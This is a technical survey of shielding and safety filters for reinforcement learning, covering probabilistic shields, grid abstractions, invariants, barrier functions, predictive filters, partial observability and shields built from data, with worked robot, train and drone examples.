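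Across all agents and limits, the relative shield broke the limit in 12 of 36 combinations. It often behaved like an ordinary shield or like no shield. Jansen and colleagues' ratio version allowed no risk in any of the models, as its formula implies when the safest action has zero risk. The pessimistic shield was also far too strict to be useful.

The constructed shields did best with agents that behave consistently. For an agent acting at random in the small drone model, the offline shield allowed 72% of choices, the same as the ordinary shield, while the memoryless shield allowed 81% at a limit of 20%. A random agent probably repeats a history too rarely for the log to help.

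The extra permissiveness requires more time and memory. In the small drone model, the online shield processed about 700 queries per second, compared with 2,700 for the ordinary shield, and used about 430 megabytes more than the simulator alone. Most of the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. Because these models are small and the agents had finished training, the results are weak evidence of how such shields affect learning.

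*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method that restricts the agent's actions so that the total probability of an accident stays within a limit both during and after training. An accident late in a run counts as much as an early one. Earlier methods with such strict guarantees relied on linear programming, which handles only fairly small MDPs. This method uses value iteration with proven error bounds, the same kind of step-by-step calculation that produces $v_h$.

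Both this method and the shields of Heck and colleagues assume that the safety-relevant probabilities are known exactly. If the model puts an action's risk of a crash at 1% when the true risk is 2%, a shield with a 1% threshold will allow it, and 100 such actions have an 87% chance of causing at least one crash. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead use models estimated from data.

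## Continuous states and actions in robotics and control

A robot's position, speed and heading are real numbers, and so are the commands it sends to its motors. The safety game needs finitely many states and actions, so engineers have to represent these values in a finite form. They can divide the values into cells and solve the game on the cells, or describe the safe states with a formula that a program can check without listing every state.

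### Dividing the state space into cells

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build a grid model of a small robot with position $(x, y)$ and heading $\theta$. Every $\tau = 0.1$ seconds the robot receives a speed $v$ and a turning rate $a$, and it moves to

$$x' = x + \tau v\cos\theta + w_1, \qquad y' = y + \tau v \sin\theta + w_2, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \tau a + w_3$$

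The disturbances $w_1$ and $w_2$ are at most 0.01 in either direction, and $w_3$ is at most 0.02 radians. The construction has five steps:

1. Divide the states into cells and choose a finite set of commands. Here there are 5 speeds and 17 turning rates, which makes 85 commands.
2. For each cell and command, find every cell the robot could be in one step later, from any starting point in the cell and with any disturbance.
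3. Mark a cell as unsafe if any part of it touches an obstacle.
4. Solve the safety game on the cells, with the environment choosing among the possible next cells.
5. In operation, look up the cell that contains the current state and allow the commands listed for it.

Suppose the robot drives along the $x$ axis at speed 0.4 from somewhere in the cell between 0 and 0.1. One step later it is between 0.03 and 0.15, which covers parts of two cells, so the model allows a transition to either. The modeled robot can therefore advance by a whole cell width of 0.1 at every step, although the real robot advances by at most 0.05. Cells of width 0.06 reduce the error, because the modeled robot then advances by at most 0.06 per step.

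Every path of the real robot is also a path in the model, so a shield that wins the game on the cells is safe for the robot at every step. The game may have no solution even when a safe controller exists. Corsi and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because no algorithm can solve the exact problem for every nonlinear system. The model leaves out the time between steps, during which this robot can move by 0.04, so a designer has to draw the obstacles slightly larger than they are.

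The number of cells limits the method. With 100 cells per variable, two variables need $10^4$ cells and six need $10^{12}$. A drone has six variables if the model contains only its position and velocity in three dimensions. With 85 commands and one bit for each combination of cell and command, its table would take about 11 terabytes. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need $10^{24}$ cells.

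For the small robot with three variables, the offline computation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid. On the finest grid, which has about four times as many cells, it took 19 minutes.

### Obstacles that the robot discovers on the way

The robot can detect obstacles only within a small square around it, so the safety rule changes as it moves. On the coarsest grid, the square has 400 position cells, each either blocked or free. Computing a shield for every arrangement would require solving $2^{400}$ games.

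Corsi and colleagues instead solve 400 games in advance, one for each cell that might be blocked. At run time, the program keeps only the commands that the shields for all the blocked cells allow. This can leave a state with no command, for example between two obstacles where one shield allows only left turns and the other only right turns. The program removes such states with the deletion procedure that computes a winning region. The procedure runs faster here because the individual shields have already ruled out most moves.

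There might also be an obstacle just outside the visible square. The shield therefore treats the edge of the square as a wall, so the robot always has a way to stay inside the area it has seen. After each step, the program computes a shield for the new view. If this shield has no safe command for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield. Corsi and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

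They tested the method in simulation on 70 random navigation tasks for each of three grids. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than solving the game from scratch. Most of this range is longer than the robot's 0.1-second time step, and a moving robot, unlike a simulation, can't wait for the result. The robot got stuck in some of the simulations, which they describe as a known problem with shields.

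### Replacing the grid with an invariant

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the grid by using an invariant, a condition that is true in every starting state, false in every unsafe state, and stays true once it is true. The invariant replaces the winning region, but its proof covers only one particular control program.

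Their method starts from a neural network that reinforcement learning has already trained. A search procedure looks for a much simpler program that imitates the network. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the program computes the command $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$. A solver then looks for a polynomial $E$ that meets three conditions:

- $E(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state $s$.
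- $E(s) \le 0$ for every starting state $s$.
- $E(s') \le E(s)$ whenever the program takes the system from $s$ to $s'$.

The third condition ensures that $E$ never rises while the program is in control, so a system that starts with $E \le 0$ can't reach an unsafe state. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the procedure tries again with a smaller set of starting states and looks for further programs to cover the rest.

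At runtime, the shield predicts the next state under the network's command. If $E \le 0$ in that state, the shield allows the command, because the simple program could still take over safely from there. Otherwise, the shield uses the program's command.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. The table lists five of these systems and the number of cells each would need in a grid with 100 cells per variable.

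| System | Variables | Cells in a grid | Time to build the shield | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | $10^4$ | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | $10^8$ | 185 s | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | $10^{16}$ | 609 s | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | $10^{32}$ | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
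| Oscillator with filter | 18 | $10^{36}$ | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield prevented all the failures. Building it took almost as long for the pendulum as for the eight cars. The rule for the pendulum limited its lean to 23 degrees, and the procedure needed three programs to cover all the pendulum's starting states. One program was enough for the eight cars, but its invariant was harder to find. With degree-4 polynomials, verification took 540 seconds for the eight cars and 23 seconds for the pendulum.

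In the eight-car platoon and the oscillator, there were many more interventions than failures. In the platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe command right after a correction, so the shield intervened for several steps in a row. In the oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary.

A polynomial of higher degree can describe the safe region more closely, but it takes longer to find and to evaluate. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%. For the eight cars, the solver found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

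The proofs concern a simplified version of each system. Zhu and colleagues replaced the differential equations with steps of 0.01 seconds and approximated any non-polynomial terms with polynomials. The guarantee covers the real system only to the extent that these approximations are accurate.

Building a new shield takes less time than training a new network. When the pole in a balancing task was lengthened by 0.15 metres, building a new shield took 239 seconds, while networks of the size used in that task took at least 1,500 seconds to train.

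### Safety proofs with unknown parameters

A person can also write the invariant and prove it correct. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer program with differential equations. Proofs in this logic also cover the time between the program's decisions.

Their first example is a train that must stop before a point $e$. In each control cycle of at most $T$ seconds, the controller either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. For a train at position $x$ with speed $v$, the invariant is $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means that the train can still stop in time. Braking is always allowed. Accelerating is allowed only if

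$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \;\le\; e$$

The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for a whole cycle and then braked. Suppose the train travels at 40 metres per second, with $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$ and $T = 1$. It needs 800 metres to stop if it brakes immediately, and it may accelerate only if at least 861 metres remain. Once an engineer proves the invariant, the shield only has to evaluate this inequality, whatever the agent has learned about speed, energy use or passenger comfort.

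The proof uses an exact braking rate, which a railway may not know. In the second example, the agent commands an acceleration $u$ and the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$, so it can rely on a braking rate of $\underline{\theta}B - \bar\varphi$. With $\underline{\theta} = 0.8$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$, this rate is 0.7, and the train from the first example has to allow 1,143 metres to stop. If measurements during the journey improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 889 metres. The engineer proves the invariant once for all values of the bounds, so the train needs no new proof when they improve. Feng and colleagues also require that better bounds never make the shield stricter, because otherwise a measurement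 could turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

The third example is a track whose slope is unknown and varies. The engineer has to know how quickly the slope's effect on the train's acceleration can change, for example by at most 0.0001 metres per second squared for each metre of track. If a measurement shows that the slope adds at most 0.02 metres per second squared at one point, it can add at most 0.07 at a point 500 metres further on. The shield then has to assume the worst possible slope only where it has no measurement nearby.

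Because the measurements are noisy, the bounds can be wrong, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues let the agent learn which measurements to use for its bounds, and thus how to allocate a limited risk budget. The method's main drawback is that an expert has to write the model, find the invariant and prove it.

### Barrier functions and the nearest safe command

Control engineers have developed similar methods called safety filters. One kind uses a barrier function, which is nonnegative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how quickly the function's value may fall, which constrains the command.

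The car heading for a cliff, which can brake at 5 metres per second squared, shows how this works. Let $d$ be its distance from the edge and $v$ its speed. Its stopping distance is $v^2/10$, so a suitable barrier function is

$$b = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

This is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully now. If the car accelerates at rate $u$, then $b$ changes at the rate $-v - vu/5$. The filter requires this rate to be at least $-\alpha b$, where the designer chooses the constant $\alpha$. Solving for the command gives

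$$u \;\le\; 5\left(\frac{\alpha b}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 20 metres per second and with $\alpha = 1$, the limits are:

| Distance from the edge | $b$ | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 |

The filter then returns the allowed command closest to the one the agent proposed:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\; (u - u_{\text{proposed}})^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition on } u$$

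At 50 metres, the filter changes a proposal to accelerate at 1 into braking at 2.5, but leaves a proposal to brake at 4 unchanged. The barrier function can shrink towards zero but never become negative. Full braking always meets the condition, so the filter always has an allowed command to choose. The inequality also avoids the need to list the allowed commands, of which there are infinitely many.

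A barrier filter usually intervenes earlier than a shield with minimal interference. At 50 metres, a shield that makes ten decisions per second would let the car accelerate at 1 m/s², because a tenth of a second later the car would still have 48 metres left and a stopping distance of 40.4 metres. With a higher $\alpha$, the filter intervenes later and brakes harder. *SEO* (2023) describes a steering filter that uses a car's distance from an obstacle and its angle to the obstacle to correct steering commands that would take the car out of the safe set.

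Action projection chooses the safe command nearest to the original. This changes each command as little as possible, but may not be best over a whole run. Corsi and colleagues use projection for their navigation robot and note that how best to choose the substitute command is still an open problem. For learning, action replacement did better than projection on average in the comparison by Krasowski and colleagues described earlier, though only on two small simulated tasks.

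### Predictive filters

Barrier functions are hard to find for complicated systems. A predictive filter avoids this by searching for a plan at every step. Given the current state $s_0$ and a model $f$ of the system, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, u_k),\;\; s_0, \dots, s_N \text{ safe},\;\; s_N \in S_f$$

where $S_f$ is a set of states in which the system can stay safe for ever, such as all states in which a car is standing still. The filter carries out $u_0$ and plans again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one.

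The condition on the last state is the main difference from the shield for Atari games described earlier, which only checked that a safe path existed for the next few steps. With this condition, a plan of $N$ steps is enough to guarantee safety indefinitely, provided the model is exact.

A filter that only prevents violations doesn't ensure that the system converges to a desired state or path. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add stability guarantees to ensure this convergence, and demonstrate them with a driver-assistance system that keeps a car on a reference path.

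Another group of filters uses a backup controller supplied by the designer, such as the simple program of Zhu and colleagues, and so doesn't need to optimise a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such methods: backup barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. It compares them by the set of situations in which each filter leaves the command unchanged, a measure similar to how close a shield comes to minimal interference.

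The 2024 review "The Safety Filter", by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, covers these methods together. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which cites the review, describes a safety filter as a component that detects and modifies actions that could lead to a later violation, a description that also fits shields. The methods differ mainly in how they represent the safe states. A shield computed on a grid stores a table, a barrier filter evaluates a function, and a predictive filter stores only $S_f$ and searches for a path to it.

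### Rules about numbers

The formulas in the earlier sections combine facts that are either true or false, such as "the valve is open". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow conditions on numbers inside the formula. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the system answers with a whole number $y$. The rule is

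$$G\big((x < 10 \rightarrow X(y > 9)) \;\wedge\; (x \ge 10 \rightarrow y \le x)\big)$$

Suppose the environment outputs 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent responds with 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four responses follow the rule. At the fifth step, $y$ must be above 9 because the previous $x$ was 5, and at most 10 because $x$ is now 10. The shield therefore changes 11 to 10, the only integer that meets both conditions.

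Although $x$ can take infinitely many values, only three cases matter for the rule. If $x$ is at least 10, the system can choose $y$ to make both $y > 9$ and $y \le x$ true, or only one of them. If $x$ is 9, it must make exactly one true. If $x$ is below 9, it can make one true or neither. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data types can be satisfied, finds these cases automatically. The synthesis program then replaces each condition with a true-or-false variable and solves an ordinary safety game. At run time, the shield chooses a safe combination of true and false values, and the solver finds a number that produces it. The solver can also find the number closest to the agent's proposal, which is again action projection.

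Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the shield is correct for any kind of data where a solver can always decide the formulas involved. In tests on 13 rules, the shield took 0.157 milliseconds on average to compute the final output, compared with 0.557 for an earlier method by Wu and colleagues. Returning the number closest to the proposal raised the shield's time to about 0.17 milliseconds.

However, each condition compares numbers from the same step, so the rule can't describe how a vehicle moves. For instance, it can't express that the next position equals the current position plus the distance travelled. A designer has to work out the effects of the movement beforehand and write them into the rule, for example as a minimum distance at which the car must turn.

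### Running the shield only where it might be needed

Calling a solver at every step can take much longer than running the neural network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on Particle World, a simple simulation in which an agent moves to a target while avoiding obstacles. Computation took 31 to 40 times as long with the shield as without it, partly because the shield had to enforce 1,000 formulas. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

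They therefore turn the shield off wherever they can prove the network is safe without it. Before deployment, a sampling program divides the network's possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't. A verifier then tries to prove that the network never breaks the rule in the seemingly safe regions, and reclassifies a region as unsafe if it finds a counterexample. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions, so another program merges them into fewer, larger ones, which may include some safe inputs. In operation, the shield runs only when the current input is in one of the merged regions.

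| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Running time with the shield on only in unsafe regions | 13–21.5 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29–45% | 1–62% |

Each column covers five trained agents, and running times are relative to the same agent without a shield. In Mapless Navigation, a robot has to find its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors. The guarantee is weaker there because Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the sampling program, which classifies regions correctly only with high probability. For Particle World, the verifier took about two hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors.

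The verifier also found failures that random testing had missed. The five Particle World agents were the best of more than 250, and none of them collided in 100 random trials, yet there were inputs that would make each of them collide.

This approach reduces running time, but any further training requires verifying the network again, because the map of safe regions is specific to that network. An ordinary shield stays valid when the agent learns something new.

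## When the state is uncertain or the model is wrong

If the environment makes a move the abstraction excludes, the shield enters the paradise state described earlier and allows every action from then on. Suppose the abstraction permits the level in the hot water tank to fall by at most 1 litre per second, but a pipe below the tank bursts and the level falls from 50 litres to 44 within a second. The shield then lets the agent keep the valve closed until the tank is empty. This does not contradict the theorem about the shield, which assumes that the environment follows the abstraction.

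A better option is to have a program restart the shield at 44 litres with the valve's countdown unchanged, which is possible because the tank's model keeps only the latest reading. This restores the guarantee if the event was a one-off, such as someone filling a bucket straight from the tank. It doesn't help if the pipe keeps losing 6 litres a second, because the valve can add at most 2. The sensible response is then to switch off the heater, but the model doesn't include that action.

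Some faults produce readings that are consistent with the model. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 50 litres. The abstraction allows the reading to stay the same from one second to the next, whether the valve is open or closed, so a constant reading of 50 fits the model. The shield therefore permits both valve settings throughout, and the agent can flood the house.

### Checking the model while the system runs

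Safety proofs for physical machines have the same limit. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a partial remedy, Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex. It derives a runtime check from a verified model written in differential dynamic logic, the logic used for the train in the previous section.

The check tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that a program can't do this by running the model, because the model contains differential equations and leaves some choices open. ModelPlex instead uses an automatic proof to reduce the model to a formula that a program can evaluate quickly.

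The model assumes that the train brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so from 40 metres per second it predicts a speed of 39 after one second. If wet leaves on the rails cut the braking rate to 0.6, the measured speed is 39.4. No run of the model produces that speed after one second, so the check fails.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats control decisions that violate the model differently from physical effects that do. The monitor can discard such a control decision before it reaches the motors and use a fallback instead, which keeps the guarantee. A physical deviation can be measured only after it has happened. The monitor detects it as early as possible, but the fallback is proven to work only if it started when the deviation did.

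The fallback may also rely on the assumption that has just failed. If the train's fallback is to brake, it needs 1,333 metres to stop at a braking rate of 0.6, instead of the expected 800. If the shield had let the train use its full allowance, it would overshoot by 533 metres, even if an alarm had been raised. Stopping at least keeps a ground robot from driving into an obstacle. For the train, it is safer to include the uncertainty in the model beforehand, as Feng and colleagues do by bounding the braking rate.

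### When the agent sees only part of the state

Even a working sensor can miss part of the state, as when a robot's camera shows the corridor ahead but not another robot around the corner. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding to the MDP a set of observations and a probability $O(z \mid s)$ of observing $z$ in state $s$.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields for POMDPs. The program keeps a set $B$ of all states the environment may be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

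$$B' = \{\, s' \mid O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s,a)(s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

Suppose the agent in the cliff world can't see which column it is in, and each move to the right carries it one or two cells. It starts in column 1 of the row above the cliff. After two moves it is in one of columns 3 to 5, and after six moves in one of columns 7 to 12. Moving down is safe only in column 12, above the goal, so the shield still blocks "down". If the agent then detects the outer wall on its right, column 12 is the only possibility left, and the shield allows "down".

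The shield allows an action only if every set of possible states that can follow is winning, meaning that some policy can avoid the unsafe states for certain and reach the goal with probability 1. Carr and colleagues rely on an earlier result that this depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is, so the shield needs no probabilities. Listing every set would be impractical, because $n$ states have $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets and one test environment has 4,232 states. They instead use a satisfiability solver, which searches for an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Every shield took at most a few minutes to compute.

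They also prove that the guarantee holds despite certain modelling errors. If the rule only specifies what to avoid, the model may contain transitions that don't exist, as with ordinary abstractions. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, though their probabilities can be wrong. Otherwise, a door that exists only in the model could make a dead end look like a route to the goal, and the shield would let the agent enter it. Both theorems assume that the observations are modelled correctly. If the wall sensor in the cliff world can give a false alarm that the model leaves out, the set can shrink to column 12 while the agent is still above the cliff.

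Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six small grid environments with rare rewards. The table gives the number of safety violations (at most one per episode) over 5,000 episodes for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments. In the last two rows, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes before the change.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
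|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acts falls from 1 to 0. The agent increasingly experiences the penalties for actions the shield would have blocked, and it learns to imitate the shield. The count during learning was low partly because the shield was still blocking many actions, but the count after learning shows that the agent had learned most of the rule.

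These results look better than those of the Snake experiments described earlier, where agents trained with a shield did worse after losing it than agents that had never had one. In Snake, the shield was removed all at once. The rewards here were also so rare that unshielded agents struggled to find them. In the Evade environment, where the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, a random policy succeeded about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Even switching the shield off suddenly led to about half as many violations as training without one. But 5 violations still occurred, and Carr and colleagues recommend phasing the shield out where it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

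Some agents had no shield but received the set $B$ as an extra input. This helped them learn, but it didn't make them safe, because the set describes where the agent may be and not what its next action may cause.

Tracking the set of possible states stops working when a noisy sensor can give any reading in any state. The set then never shrinks, and soon no action is safe in every state it contains. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, concludes that if the noise is random, the requirements or guarantees have to be probabilistic. One approach it describes lets a rover plan over a probability distribution of possible positions. Unlike set tracking, this approach requires probabilities.

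### Probabilities estimated from data

Engineers usually have to estimate probabilities from data. Suppose a drone has flown a manoeuvre some number of times and crashed in 1% of the attempts. The shield should block the manoeuvre if its risk is above 2%. A standard method by Clopper and Pearson gives a range that contains the true risk with 95% confidence:

| Flights | Crashes | Range for the true risk | Worst case within the 2% limit? |
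|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | No |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | Yes |

A shield based on the point estimate of 1% would allow the manoeuvre in all three rows. An interval MDP instead stores a range for every transition. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of all probability distributions over next states that fit the ranges. The shield plans for the worst of them:

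$$r_h(s,a) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v_{h-1}(s')$$

A shield's guarantee depends on every range containing the true transition probability, so the allowed error has to be divided among all the transitions. A model with 50 states and 4 actions has up to 10,000 transitions. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each range may miss with a probability of at most 0.05 / 10,000, or 5 in a million, so the ranges are wider than they would be at 95% confidence each.

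The resulting statement contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. With at least 95% probability over the random data, every true transition probability lies in its range, and in that case the accident risk stays below the chosen threshold whatever the agent does. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data were misleading, not the chance of an accident on each run. If they were misleading, the shield may be wrong on every run without anyone noticing.

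Data also can't show that something never happens. After a thousand flights without a crash, the risk of a crash per flight could still be as high as 0.37%, at 95% confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes either that the engineer knows which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1% and an action led to the same next state in all 368 trials, the shield can rule out other outcomes, at 95% confidence for that one probability range. A gust that occurs once in 10,000 flights falls below that minimum, so the shield may ignore it.

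Their shield gives the agent a budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed. With each action, the agent declares how it will divide the budget among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the worst-case average of these shares doesn't exceed the remaining budget. Every policy the shield allows is safe for all models within the ranges, and every policy that is safe for all of them can pass. Heck and colleagues' theorem that no shield can have both properties doesn't apply here, because it concerns shields that don't receive the agent's plans for the paths a run doesn't take. In their example of the robot sent left or right, this shield would require the agent to declare before the coin toss on which side it intends to use the dangerous exit.

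Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two variants each of Pac-Man, a media streaming task and a grid world with bombs. For every state and action, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator and built the ranges with 95% overall confidence. With small and medium samples, a shield that used point estimates earned high rewards but often broke the safety threshold. The shields that used ranges kept to the threshold but were very cautious with few samples, and in one Pac-Man variant no such shield existed until the sample size increased. With more samples, their rewards approached those of a shield that had the exact probabilities.

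The safety measurements are rough because each used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. If the samples come from a simulator, the confidence statement covers the simulator's probabilities, and extending it to the real environment needs separate justification.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no simulator, only records of how an earlier policy behaved. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen compute a shield from such records. They assume that the engineer knows the unsafe states and which transitions exist. For a state and action that occur $N$ times, each range extends from the estimate by

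$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

in both directions, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error probability for one transition. They set the total error probability to 0.1. With 800 uncertain transitions, $\delta_T$ is 0.000125, and about 1,900 observations of a state and action are needed to narrow the range to 5 percentage points either way. With four observations or fewer, $\eta$ is above 1, so the data rule out nothing.

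A shield can be combined with methods that improve an existing policy from data. One such method copies the old policy wherever there is little data, which is safe only if the old policy was safe. The shielded version removes actions whose worst-case risk is too high, including from the old policy.

Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times on four benchmarks, and the reported results are the average reward and the average of the worst ten runs. The shield helped most with small datasets. On a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs had a higher average reward than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every dataset size. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

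Much of the large gain with small datasets probably comes from what the engineer supplied, the list of unsafe states and the map of possible transitions. Where a state and action occur only a few times, the ranges contain almost no information. Like the threshold shields described earlier, this one doesn't account for past risk. If no action meets the threshold, it allows those close to the safest, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

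### Updating the shield during learning

An agent that learns in the real world has to collect the data itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026 by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, updates the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes. It again assumes that the possible transitions are known.

A cautious shield in this setting blocks actions with wide ranges, so the agent never tries them and the ranges stay wide. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. Their default method of estimating the ranges also has no statistical guarantee, because the method that has one needs more data. The shield thus reduces accidents during training but doesn't guarantee a limit on their probability.

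They ran every setting 100 times on five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. The shield was meant to keep the risk of an accident over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. The final policies had an accident in 0.0% to 4.5% of episodes in four environments and 8.3% in the fifth, where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random. In that environment the shield rarely found an action that met the threshold. The agent had also found a mediocre route early on, and the shield kept the agent on that route because its states looked safer, but they looked safer only because the agent had visited them more.

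In the "gravity" environment, where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The crash rate fell to 3.9% with the adaptive shield and to 4.5% with a shield that had the true probabilities. But the agent with the adaptive shield earned a reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the agent whose shield had the true probabilities.

The number of steps the shield looked ahead mattered greatly in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long.

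| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: accidents | Gravity: reward | Gravity: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Repeated updates also weaken any confidence statement. If ten successive shields are each correct with 95% confidence, the guaranteed probability that all ten are correct is only 50%. Reusing data causes a related difficulty. The theorem in Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues' *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) covers a set of safe states fixed before looking at the data. It no longer applies automatically if a program uses the same data to search for the set and then to update it, so the paper presents its online shield as a practical procedure motivated by the theory.

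Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, also dropped the assumption that the transitions are known. Their program records what the agent observes, such as the terrain and any neighbouring pits, and builds an MDP from these records by merging histories that seem to have the same future. During training, the shield treats an untried action as harmless so that the agent can explore, but the final shield treats it as a violation.

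The experiments compared shielded and unshielded agents on 24 slippery grids, with 30 runs of 30,000 episodes each. At first both kept falling into pits, as the cliff argument predicts for agents that start without a model. On the middle-sized grids of one type, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded ones took about twice as long. On the two largest grids of that type, the unshielded agents never reached the goal reliably. On another type, where the pits lay further from the best path, the shield made hardly any difference.

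### Labels from a neural network

In many systems, a neural network assigns the labels from camera images. If it labels the road clear when a pedestrian is there, the shield allows the car to continue, and the label trace contains nothing unusual. The network's errors therefore need a separate model.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, from April 2026, treats the camera, the surroundings and the network as a single black box that outputs each label with some probability, depending on the true state. For example, if an aircraft on a taxiway is far left of the centre line, the network may report "far left" for 96% of such images and "slightly left" for the rest. Engineers can estimate these rates from images with known positions and put ranges around them, as an interval MDP does for transition probabilities. The shield then tracks how likely each position is, given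 all the reports so far. Its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the ranges contain the true error rates.

A POMDP also assumes that the probability of an error depends only on the current state. Fog can cause the network to make the same error on a hundred images in a row, whereas in the model errors are occasional and later images correct them. An engineer can add fog to the state, but only if they anticipate it.

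*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, from June 2025, makes the network report a set of possible states instead of one. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works roughly like this for a 95% target:

1. Collect, say, 500 images with known states that the network hasn't trained on.
2. For each image, record how little probability the network gave to the true state.
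3. Sort these 500 scores from best to worst and take the 476th as the cutoff.
4. In operation, report every state whose score is at or below the cutoff.

The reported set contains the true state with at least 95% probability, however poor the network is, but a poor network produces large sets. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable for every state in the set, so a large set may leave few or no allowed actions. For example, if the set contains both "far left" and "far right", steering to either side could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

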